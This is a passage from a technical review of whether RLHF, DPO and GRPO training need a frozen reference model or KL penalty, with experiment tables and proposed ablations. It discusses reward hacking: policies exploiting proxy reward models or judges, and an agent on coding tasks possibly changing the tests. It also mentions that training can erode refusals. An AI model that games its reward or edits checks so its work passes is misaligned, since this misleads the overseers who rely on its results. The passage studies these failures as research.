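The reward model can also be updated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to the policy's responses becoming less like the SFT checkpoint's responses, which were used to train the reward model. Its method repeatedly refits the reward model for the current policy without new labels. In the paper's experiments, this method reached a higher final reward than standard RLHF with PPO, which stopped improving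 early.

A developer could instead add a specific penalty for each exploit that appears during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this approach, called Dynalize, on responses to people seeking counselling. Three language models judged the same conversations:

| Judge | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | Dynalize, peak | Dynalize, end |
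|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.13 | 4.04 |

With the reward model alone, quality fell by 0.26 to 0.50 points after its peak. With the added penalties, it fell by less than 0.1, and the peak was higher. Three judges agreed, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to fool one of them. Because the baseline was the reward model alone, the comparison doesn't show whether these penalties work better than a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

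The most direct fix is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the distance d equally across k rounds of labelling and training would raise the final gold reward by b × d × log k. Going from one round to three would therefore help as much as going from three to nine. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they had not tested.

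*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and it never disappeared completely. Restarting the policy from the base model in each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization. Restarting discards the drift from earlier rounds, so the starting checkpoint can still limit how far the policy moves even if the objective doesn't use it as a reference.

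## Reported training runs: reinforcement learning on checkable answers without the penalty

In Ackermann and colleagues' school maths experiments, the KL penalty brought no benefit when a rule checked the answers. Several published recipes for training reasoning models also omit the penalty when a program can check answers. Most of these recipes use a variant of GRPO, the algorithm used in the reset experiments.

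### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and it compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO has no critic and uses the average reward of the group of responses instead:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including any mistaken steps in a response that reaches the correct answer. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

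For a token with advantage A, the original objective is

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the responses. D is an estimate of the KL divergence from the frozen reference at that token. GRPO averages this expression over tokens and responses.

As in PPO, the clip limits each update, and only the penalty limits the total distance from the reference. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once ρ exceeds 1.2. The latest policy then generates the next batch, and ρ starts again from 1. A token that started at the frozen reference's probability of 1% and gained 20% on every batch would reach 38% in 20 batches without ρ ever exceeding 1.2. Only D measures that total change from the reference.

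### Recipes without a frozen reference

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning, has no reference model in its objective. It keeps the clip but raises the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. It also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

Other developers have also dropped the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, removes it "following DAPO". *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in maths, omits it from its objective and scores answers with a rule. Lambert reports the same choice for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. ProRL, by contrast, kept the penalty and periodically reset its reference model.

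Some of these recipes are more informative than others. In the table, "choice" means the developers trained without the penalty, and "ablation" means they compared runs with and without it.

| Work | Task | Frozen-reference penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Maths | Dropped | Choice, made with four other changes |
| *UloRL* | Long reasoning | Dropped | Choice, following DAPO |
| *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* | Maths with tools | Dropped | Choice |
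| GLM-5 and Kimi K3 | General post-training | Dropped | Choice, reported by Lambert |
| ProRL | Several checkable tasks | Kept, with resets | Choice |
| Ackermann and colleagues | School maths | Both | Ablation |

A successful run without the penalty shows only that such a run is possible. The same run might have gone as well or better with a penalty, and the model may have lost abilities its developers didn't test. DAPO's results are hard to attribute to the missing penalty because the recipe also changed the clip, the choice of groups, the averaging over tokens and the treatment of overlong answers. Recipes based on DAPO are weaker evidence than independent discoveries would be. The largest American laboratories don't publish the training objectives of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those runs use a frozen reference.

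### A matched comparison on maths

A comparison of otherwise similar runs comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 maths problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. The averages over six maths benchmarks were:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
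| GRPO without a penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO, penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO, their new method | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

The usual penalty (the second row of GRPO results) helped the 4B model on all six benchmarks and hurt the 30B model on all six. It helped the 1.7B model on three and hurt it on three. The penalty can therefore help even when the reward is checkable, since the 4B model gained nine points from it. The paper's error ranges come from resampling answers, so they don't include variation between training runs, and three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

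The differences between the last three rows suggest that how developers implement the penalty matters as much as whether they use one. In the version that collapsed, the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before comparing responses within the group. Suppose four correct answers have penalties of 0.008, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012. Their rewards are nearly equal, but dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the first an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, so a negligible difference in KL has about as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

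Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this problem, but the penalty then adjusts each token using only that token's own probabilities and does not account for its influence on later tokens. For example, a token that opens a line of reasoning might be equally probable under both models but lead to a continuation whose log-probability is 20 higher under the policy than under the reference. The usual penalty has no effect on the opening token, whereas FRPO subtracts 20β from that token's advantage because it adds up the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response. Yao and colleagues prove that the gradient of the full KL term includes this sum.

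The standard GRPO penalty therefore differs slightly from the one in the RLHF objective, so evidence against it is weaker evidence against anchoring in general. At 30B, FRPO scored eight points higher than training without a penalty, while training with the standard penalty scored almost three points lower. But at 4B the standard penalty did slightly better than FRPO, so the more accurate gradient wasn't always an advantage.

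GRPO also changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the reward's part of the gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This factor is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. The penalty isn't scaled this way, so with the same β it is about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

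### When the penalty refers to the latest policy

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found a case in which GRPO failed without its KL penalty. He trained a small transformer from scratch to reverse a string of zeros and ones, and rewarded it only if the whole answer was correct. For strings of ten tokens, a random answer succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so most groups of eight contain no success and give no advantage to any answer. The share of wrong answers after training was:

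| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Target Policy Optimization | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

This KL penalty discouraged divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch, so the reference changed with every batch. There was no pretrained model to preserve. The experiment therefore shows that limiting each update can be essential, but it provides no evidence that a frozen reference is needed.

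Clipping limits each update by stopping a token from contributing once its ratio has gone too far, but updates from other tokens can still push its probability further because they share the same parameters. The runs needed a second limit, the KL penalty, to pull the probability back. The penalty matters more when the trainer takes several passes over each batch, as Kaddour did, since the policy then has time to drift away from the model that produced the data.

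A further test supports this explanation. In a run with 32 answers per group, discarding the groups in which every answer earned the same reward increased GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups don't show which answer is better, but after the first pass they still pull the policy back towards the one that generated the batch. DAPO also discards such groups, but it has no KL term, so discarding them removes no such pull.

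Target Policy Optimization has a similar limit. For each group of answers, it computes target probabilities by multiplying the old policy's probabilities by the exponential of each answer's standardized reward, then trains the policy to match those targets. The update stops when the policy reaches the target. With ten tokens, removing the old policy's probabilities from the target raised the error from 7.4% to over 99%.

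These models are tiny, and the GRPO results were sensitive to other settings. With 32-answer groups, GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen. A developer whose run collapses without a frozen-reference penalty should try limiting drift from the latest policy, and changing the number of passes, before concluding that the frozen copy was necessary.

### How far policies move without the penalty

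A policy may also stay near its starting point without any term that keeps it there. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. They had the trained model answer problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and computed both models' next-token probabilities at every position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them and ranges from 0 to 0.69.

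After DAPO training, which has no KL penalty, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions. After training with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe, it was close to zero at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on 42,000 examples changed considerably more positions than DAPO did.

The two recipes differ in more than the penalty, including in how they clip, so the gap between 83% and 98% doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Meng, Huang and colleagues trained a 7B maths model with DAPO, without a penalty, at upper clipping limits of 1.28 and 1.2, and more positions stayed unchanged at 1.2. Clipping can therefore produce some of the restraint that people might attribute to a reference model.

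Even at positions where the models differed substantially, the trained model mostly chose tokens that were already plausible under the base model. After DAPO, its most probable token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% at only about 5% of them.

But changes at a few token positions can have a large effect. Meng, Huang and colleagues let the base model write AIME answers and replaced some of its tokens with the DAPO model's choices where the two diverged. Replacing 7.8% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, about the level of the DAPO model. Replacing 10% of the DAPO model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on a small share of the tokens, and harmful changes could be equally concentrated.

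Small changes also add up over long answers. If the policy diverged by 0.2 nats at a tenth of the positions in a 3,600-token answer, the total KL would be 72 nats. The divergence kept growing throughout the 7B training run, fastest at the positions that had changed most. Most token choices stayed the same in the measured runs, but that may not hold in a run several times as long.

A KL penalty might not restrain the most consequential choices much either. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate writing a solution from deciding whether to accept it or try again. A 300-token solution adds 300 terms to the penalty, while the decision adds only one. They conclude that the penalty constrains the writing heavily and leaves the decision relatively free. Raising the probability of trying again from 10% to 90% adds only about 1.8 nats, which lowers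 the reward by 0.035 points at β = 0.02. Their analysis leaves out clipping and they didn't test removing the penalty, but the result fits the finding that a few tokens can change the outcome.

### Earlier skills

Measuring forgetting tests more directly whether a policy needs an anchor to preserve its existing abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with GRPO, using the same prompts. The GRPO runs used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

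As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on the older benchmarks barely changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost earlier skills, most clearly in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop elsewhere. A frozen-reference penalty therefore wasn't needed to preserve the measured skills in these runs.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. In a small experiment, they trained a network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, so many policies could reach perfect accuracy. The KL from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing task. Measures of how far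 the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL on the new task explained 71%.

This KL averages over the *starting* model's responses, while the RLHF penalty averages over the policy's. In the digit experiment, the KL in the direction RLHF uses predicted almost as well, at 93%.

To test whether the distance itself mattered, the researchers calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a policy trained by reinforcement learning matched that policy's balance between learning and forgetting. So the advantage seems to come from the answers the model learns to give, and another method can get it by choosing suitable answers.

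Reinforcement learning tends to find such answers because it trains on the policy's own samples. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | Uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside data | No |
| SimPO | Outside data | Yes |

The two methods that trained on the policy's own responses reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. SimPO's KL was large here but small in Meng, Xia and Chen's experiments, perhaps because the training responses came from different sources. In this test, the preferred responses came from outside data and the rejected ones from another model, while their "instruct" experiments used the starting model's own responses. A reference-free method may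 therefore stay close to the starting model only if its training data already resemble that model's responses.

The results also appear to conflict with InstructGPT, where a much stronger KL penalty failed to restore two reading-comprehension scores. The two findings are compatible if KL on the training prompts predicts forgetting on average but not for every ability. A correlation that explains 71% of the variation leaves room for such exceptions. InstructGPT was also trained against a learned reward on a broad mixture of prompts, which could have changed different skills. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on one task disrupts others, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

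### Variety of answers

According to one theorem, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever correct policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof treats training as a series of idealized steps, each of which projects the policy onto a set of better ones. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently, which affects how varied the model's answers are.

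In the earlier example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If B and C are both correct and equally good, the smallest-KL solution keeps B three times as probable as C. Training by exact gradient steps, with a separate adjustable score for each response, does not preserve that ratio. The first step raises B's score three times as much as C's because B starts out three times as probable, and the imbalance then grows. By the time A has dropped to 3%, B is at 91% and C at 6%, a ratio of more than 14 to 1.

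At the optimum with a KL penalty, by contrast, the ratio stays at 3 to 1 for every β, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. In this example, a frozen reference can therefore preserve variety that would be lost by only starting from the same checkpoint. A real network shares parameters between responses and trains on random samples, so the example shows how variety could be lost but can't be used to predict how much.

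Away from that optimum, however, the usual KL penalty does little to stop a policy from dropping one of two equally good answers, as the two-response example showed. Averaging over the reference's responses penalizes this more heavily. If one answer falls from 50% to 0.1%, the usual penalty is 0.69 nats, while this one is 2.76 and keeps rising as the answer gets rarer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) treats the choice of divergence as a neglected way to prevent the loss of diversity. Its method includes a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses samples from both the starting model and the new policy. The paper criticizes developers' choice of divergence, but its remedy still depends on the starting model.

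In tests by Yao and colleagues, switching the KL penalty from its usual direction to the opposite one lowered average pass@16 from 52.4% to 47.8%. They used Qwen3 1.7B and the same estimator for both directions, and the usual direction scored higher on five of six benchmarks. They suspect that the opposite direction kept the policy more random than is useful for maths. Variety among tokens helps only if it leads to different *correct* solutions, and a penalty can also preserve the starting model's undesirable tendencies.

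Pass@16 partly reflects useful variety, because a model that always makes the same mistake gains nothing from 16 attempts. In the main comparison, GRPO without a penalty raised pass@16 by 9 to 13 points over the base models, so any loss of variety was too small to cancel the gain in accuracy at 16 attempts, though it might matter at several hundred.

Clipping can preserve variety without a reference model. Meng, Huang and colleagues' two DAPO runs had no KL penalty but used different upper clipping limits, which control how quickly unlikely tokens can gain probability. The policy with the higher limit had more entropy at the positions where it differed from the base model, while the one with the lower limit concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

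### Safety behaviour

None of the six older benchmarks in Shenfeld and colleagues' study tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The maths comparisons by Yao and colleagues don't measure refusals either. A change confined to the first few tokens of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance without changing maths scores or most token probabilities. Developers who drop the penalty therefore need to test refusals separately. So do those who keep it, because the training code usually computes the KL only on the prompts in the run.

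Maths problems are also well suited to training without the penalty, because a policy has few ways to get the correct final answer without doing at least some of the maths. Coding tasks are easier to cheat on, as in the earlier example, and an agent that can edit files or run commands may be able to change the tests. A program checks the result in both cases, so a verifiable reward isn't necessarily hard to cheat.

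## Experiments that would decide whether the reference is needed

Most studies that removed the reference also changed something else. For example, SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, and DAPO changes the clipping. The experiments proposed in this section are meant to separate the effects of these changes. Published studies include parts of them, but no study appears to include the full set.

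### Four rival hypotheses

The pair-information hypothesis is that the reference model provides information about each pair that is not available to the loss from any other source. Two pairs may have responses of the same lengths, yet the SFT checkpoint may assign the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one in the first pair and only a slightly higher probability in the second. If DPO needs this information, replacing the true reference margin with a number that takes less compute to obtain should make the trained model worse, however carefully the developer tunes everything else.

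The length hypothesis is that the reference margin only evens out the pairs' weights in training, mostly by correcting for length. If so, an offset calculated from the lengths of the two responses should work as well as the true margin, and both should work better than no offset.

According to the drift hypothesis, the reference only slows the policy's movement away from the SFT checkpoint, which a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would also do. If so, the reference should give no advantage once the learning rate and stopping point are tuned separately for training with and without it, and policies at the same KL from the SFT checkpoint should be equally good.

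The exploitation hypothesis is that the reference matters only when the policy can raise its reward without improving its answers. If so, a KL penalty should help when the reward model is weak or the judge is easily fooled, but not when the reward is reliable.

Several of these could be true at once. For example, DPO might need only a length correction, while RLHF with a learned reward might need to keep the policy close to a reference model.

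### Seven arms for DPO

All seven arms (versions of the training run) use the same loss:

−log σ( β × [ policy margin − m ] )

They differ in the offset m, and the last one adds a penalty:

| Arm | Offset m for a pair |
|---|---|
| True | Its reference margin |
| Zero | 0 |
| Constant | The same number for every pair |
| Length | The margin predicted from the lengths of its two responses |
| Shuffled | The reference margin of another pair with similar lengths |
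| Moving | Its margin under a reference that follows the policy |
| Zero plus KL | 0, with a KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy |

Researchers can store the offsets before training, as in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025). The first five arms can then use the same training program and differ only in their stored offsets.

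The constant arm needs a sensible range of values to search. *sDPO* (2024), which trains in stages and uses each stage's model as the next reference, reports an average reference margin of −38.6 under the SFT model and −25.1 under the first-stage model. A constant near the dataset's average would give the typical pair a starting weight near 0.5. SimPO's constant is positive, so the search should cover both signs.

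β determines how much the offset matters at the start of training. With an offset of zero, a pair with a policy margin of −38.6 has a starting weight of 0.98 at β = 0.1 but only 0.60 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.5 under ordinary DPO. The zero arm should therefore start much like DPO when β is small. Yet in the deletion test by Liu and colleagues, the best β without a reference was 100. Scores for every arm across the whole range of β would help explain this result.

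Published methods with constant margins don't quite test this arm. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes adding a constant to the reference margin, not replacing the margin with one. *AlphaDPO* (2024) argues that a uniform reference makes the reference margin constant, which would make SimPO a special case of DPO. But if the reference is uniform over tokens, this holds only when both responses have the same length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each extra token lowers a response's log-probability under the reference by 11.8, so if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the reference margin is about −1,180. A uniform reference is therefore an extreme version of the length arm.

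A more realistic length arm would fit a straight line to the true margins as a function of length difference. If the margin falls by 0.9 for each token by which the preferred response is longer, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer gets an offset of −90, whatever its text. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) shows that adding a length term to the DPO loss, as R-DPO does, is equivalent to rescaling the reference's probabilities according to response length. R-DPO still keeps the original reference, though, whereas the length arm would discard it.

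For the shuffled arm, researchers would group pairs with similar preferred-response lengths and similar rejected-response lengths, then shuffle the margins within each group. Three pairs with margins of −80, −60 and −10 might receive −10, −80 and −60. The margins would keep their overall spread and their relation to length, but would no longer describe the pairs they are assigned to.

### What the DPO comparisons would show

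The main test of the pair-information hypothesis is whether the true arm beats both the length arm and the shuffled arm. Neither comparison is enough alone. Offsets predicted from length vary less than true margins, which could itself make the length arm do worse. Shuffling preserves the spread of the true margins but adds noise to the starting weights. If the part of the margin that length doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 30, the starting mismatch between policy margin and offset has a standard deviation of 30 in the length arm and about 42 in the shuffled arm.

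If the true arm beats both, the pair-specific part of the margin matters, but its only effect may be to even out the starting weights. An unusual name or a long quotation can lower a response's probability, just as length does. Researchers could check this by measuring how widely the starting weights vary in each arm and testing whether that variation predicts the final scores.

Comparing the length arm with the constant arm tests the length hypothesis. A large gap would show that correcting for length is useful, while no gap would suggest that a reference margin helps for some other reason, if it helps at all. Comparing the constant arm with the zero arm shows whether a constant is worth tuning.

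The drift hypothesis predicts that the zero arm will match the true arm after tuning. If it doesn't, the zero-plus-KL arm tests whether directly limiting distance from the reference closes the gap. If it does, DPO needs a limit on distance but not an offset for each pair. This arm still needs a reference model during training to score fresh responses.

The arm with a moving reference tests whether the reference should stay frozen. Gorbatovski and colleagues' TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, scored higher than DPO at the same KL from the SFT checkpoint. This is some evidence that the gain doesn't come only from letting the policy drift further from that checkpoint.

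Testing the exploitation hypothesis in DPO requires a second set of labels, because DPO has no separate reward to exploit. Researchers could train every arm once on accurate labels and once on labels from a weak reward model that overrates long answers. Random errors would be a poor substitute, because they can restrain the policy instead of giving it a consistent flaw to exploit. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026), flipping 5% of the labels at random reduced DPO's final margin from 1,041 to 114.

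### Parts that researchers have already run

Pan and colleagues ran a small test of pair-specific information. They split UltraFeedback into two halves and trained a separate reference on each. They then trained a Qwen 2.5 3B policy on one half, using either the reference that had seen those pairs or the one that had not. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Pairs used to train the policy | SFT reference | Reference trained on the same pairs | Reference trained on the other half |
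|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Second half | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

A reference that had seen the same pairs did better both times, as the pair-information hypothesis predicts. But the gaps of 1.0 and 0.3 points are smaller than the standard error of a single score, so they could easily be due to chance.

No published study appears to have shuffled reference margins among pairs. The nearest result comes from *ADPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of DPO with a different anchoring structure. In one noisy test scenario, the variant still beat DPO by 8 to 15% with a random, untrained reference, and fully training the reference added only 2 to 3%. This suggests that the reference's information about the responses contributed little in that scenario. But the variant's loss also differs from DPO's, so the experiment can't replace the shuffled arm.

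Yuan and colleagues tested half of the zero arm with HyPO, which sets only negative reference margins to zero. They also describe RainbowPO, which mixes the usual reference with a constant margin. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt-blind reference, which partly covers the length arm because it corrects for length without measuring how well the response fits the prompt, but it still depends on the response's wording. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on sampled responses to DPO but kept the reference margins.

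Xu and colleagues come closest to a crossed design. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without a reference and with and without label smoothing. Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance of being wrong, here 5%, so the loss pushes a margin back down once it grows too large. On IFEval, an instruction-following test that needs no judge model, removing the reference raised the score by an average of 1.2 points. Adding smoothing raised it by another 1.1 points without a reference but lowered it by 1.0 with one.

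The drift hypothesis would predict this pattern if smoothing and the reference both limit drift, since each would then help only when the other is missing. But the reference limited drift only weakly in these experiments, as DPO's margin in one run still reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. The comparison still doesn't isolate the reference, because the experiments mostly used each method's default settings, and the arms without a reference used SimPO's length normalization and target margin.

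*AMoPO* tested adding a reference and removing length normalization, but only in separate ablations. Making both changes in one run would show whether the reference becomes useful once the loss no longer corrects for length.

### Old pairs and fresh pairs

The DPO arms should run on two kinds of data, one with responses from other models and one with responses from the policy's own starting checkpoint. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on UltraFeedback prompts. On the model's own responses, the reference margins were closer to zero on average and varied less. Shao and colleagues conclude that training can work without the reference on such data.

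The length hypothesis predicts the same thing if the responses also differ less in length. Pan and colleagues measured the length gap between the two responses in each pair as a share of the longer one. It averaged 0.47 in the original dataset, but 0.30 and 0.22 in datasets they generated with Llama and Qwen. SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.6 and 9.9 points with the original pairs, but DPO led by 2.5 and 0.5 points with the new ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that dividing by length helps less when the lengths are already similar.

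But the starting models changed along with the data, from models with only supervised fine-tuning to finished chat models. Shao and colleagues also report that SimPO had unexpected problems on responses from other models, which is hard to reconcile with its lead in Pan and colleagues' tests. Training the same checkpoint on each kind of data would separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

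### The reinforcement learning grid

For RLHF, the main experiment should train policies with and without the KL penalty, using a reliable reward and an exploitable one in each case. All runs should use the same prompts and starting policy. On maths problems, a rule can provide the reliable reward and a small language model the exploitable one. For chat, researchers can adapt the gold-reward design by training some policies directly on the gold reward model and others on a weaker proxy. People or a separate judge should also score the answers, because a policy can learn to exploit the gold model too.

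The grid also needs several learning rates. Four penalty strengths (including zero), three learning rates and two rewards give 24 settings. Running each setting with three seeds takes 72 training runs for one model size. Comparing stopping times requires no extra training runs, because researchers can score saved checkpoints.

The exploitation hypothesis predicts that the penalty will help more with the exploitable reward than with the reliable one, even when every arm uses its own best learning rate and stopping point. The experiment should report the penalty's effect with the exploitable reward minus its effect with the reliable one. In the maths experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, this difference was 54 points for the 1.5B policy and 11 for the 0.5B policy. These differences are large, but they were measured at one penalty strength and at the end of training. A low learning rate or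 an early stop might remove much of the difference.

If the penalty no longer helps once the learning rate and stopping point are tuned, the drift hypothesis is the better explanation. If it still helps, the next step is to compare policies trained with and without it at equal KL. A higher true score with the penalty would mean that it improves the direction in which the policy moves, as well as limiting the distance.

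### Controls

Every arm needs the same number of tuning runs. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tuned the learning rate for each. A fairer search would give both methods twelve trials in the first stage. In the RLHF grid, arms without a penalty have no β to tune, so those trials should be used to test lower learning rates and tighter clipping, which can substitute for the penalty if the drift hypothesis is right.

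The experiments also need to control for compute. Pan and colleagues compared their two-run method with ordinary DPO trained for two epochs. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, DPO scored 36.3 after one epoch and 35.2 after two, while their method scored 39.3, so extra training alone does not explain their gain.

Researchers should compare the arms both at their best checkpoints and at equal KL from the original SFT checkpoint. The comparison at the best checkpoints shows whether a developer loses anything by dropping the reference. The comparison at equal KL shows whether the reference does anything besides limit how far the model moves from the SFT checkpoint. Longer answers usually have a higher total KL, so the results should also include KL per token. Researchers should choose the best checkpoints on different prompts from those in the final test, because otherwise an arm with noisier scores is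 more likely to have a checkpoint that scores well by chance.

Training should continue well past the best checkpoint, because some differences appear only then. Average scores can hide these differences. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on the MATH benchmark with a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. On the questions that were hardest for the original model, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest questions, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%.

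The experiments need to cover at least two model sizes, preferably far apart. In Yao and colleagues' maths experiments, the standard penalty helped a 4B model but hurt a 30B one, so a result at one size might reverse at another.

The tests should cover every function that people attribute to the reference. Besides answer quality, they should measure maths, coding and knowledge to detect forgetting, and count the different good answers in repeated samples to measure variety. Safety tests should include both dangerous requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, since a policy that refuses everything would pass a test with only dangerous requests.

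### How many prompts and seeds

Suppose two arms have win rates near 50% against the same baseline, and researchers want to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each arm answers a separate set of prompts, the number needed per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03²

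which is about 4,400. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts (Liu and colleagues count 804). By the same formula, it can reliably detect a difference of only about 7 points. The limit is lower when win rates are further from 50%. It was about 5 points at the win rates in Liu and colleagues' deletion test, which found a gap of 3.4.

Pairing reduces these numbers. When both arms answer the same prompts, a prompt on which both win or both lose doesn't contribute to the difference. Only the prompts with different outcomes matter. If D is the share of such prompts, then

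n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If two independent sets of answers each win half the time, their outcomes differ on 50% of prompts, so the comparison needs the original 4,400 prompts. If the outcomes differ on only 25%, for instance because one arm alone wins on 14% and the other alone on 11%, about 2,200 prompts are enough. At that rate, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts could detect a difference of about 5 points.

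Several of the hypotheses predict that two arms will be equal, which requires a different calculation. Failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equality if the test was too small to detect one. Researchers must show that the plausible range for the difference lies within limits set in advance, such as 3 points either way. Comparing the six other DPO arms with the true arm also increases the chance of a false positive unless each comparison meets a stricter standard.

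| Aim | Share of prompts with different outcomes | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 3 points, separate prompts | – | 4,400 per arm |
| Detect 3 points, same prompts | 25% | 2,200 |
| Detect 3 points, same prompts | 15% | 1,300 |
| Detect 3 points in any of six comparisons, same prompts | 25% | 3,400 |
| Show that a difference is under 3 points, same prompts | 25% | 2,400 |

The last row assumes the true difference is zero. The RLHF grid needs larger samples because it compares two differences, each with its own error. With separate prompts for each combination of penalty and reward, detecting a 3-point difference between the two effects takes about 8,700 prompts per combination.

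More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation of SimPO's IFEval score across five seeds reached 1.4 points. With that much variation, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 points with five seeds per arm and about 4.3 with three. Using the same seeds and data order in every arm may reduce the variation in the difference between arms. Repeating the whole process, including supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, would better show how far the result generalizes.

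The seven DPO arms require 119 runs for each model and dataset, with twelve tuning runs and five final seeds per arm. That is a lot for one academic group, but runs on UltraFeedback are short. Researchers could start with the true, zero, constant, length and shuffled arms, which are enough to test the pair-information and length hypotheses.

### Results for and against each hypothesis

Researchers should publish their criteria before training starts, because almost any pattern of results can be explained afterwards. With 3 points as the smallest difference of interest, the criteria could be:

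| Hypothesis | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair information | The true arm beats the length and shuffled arms by at least 3 points, at their best checkpoints and at equal KL | The length or shuffled arm comes within 3 points of the true arm |
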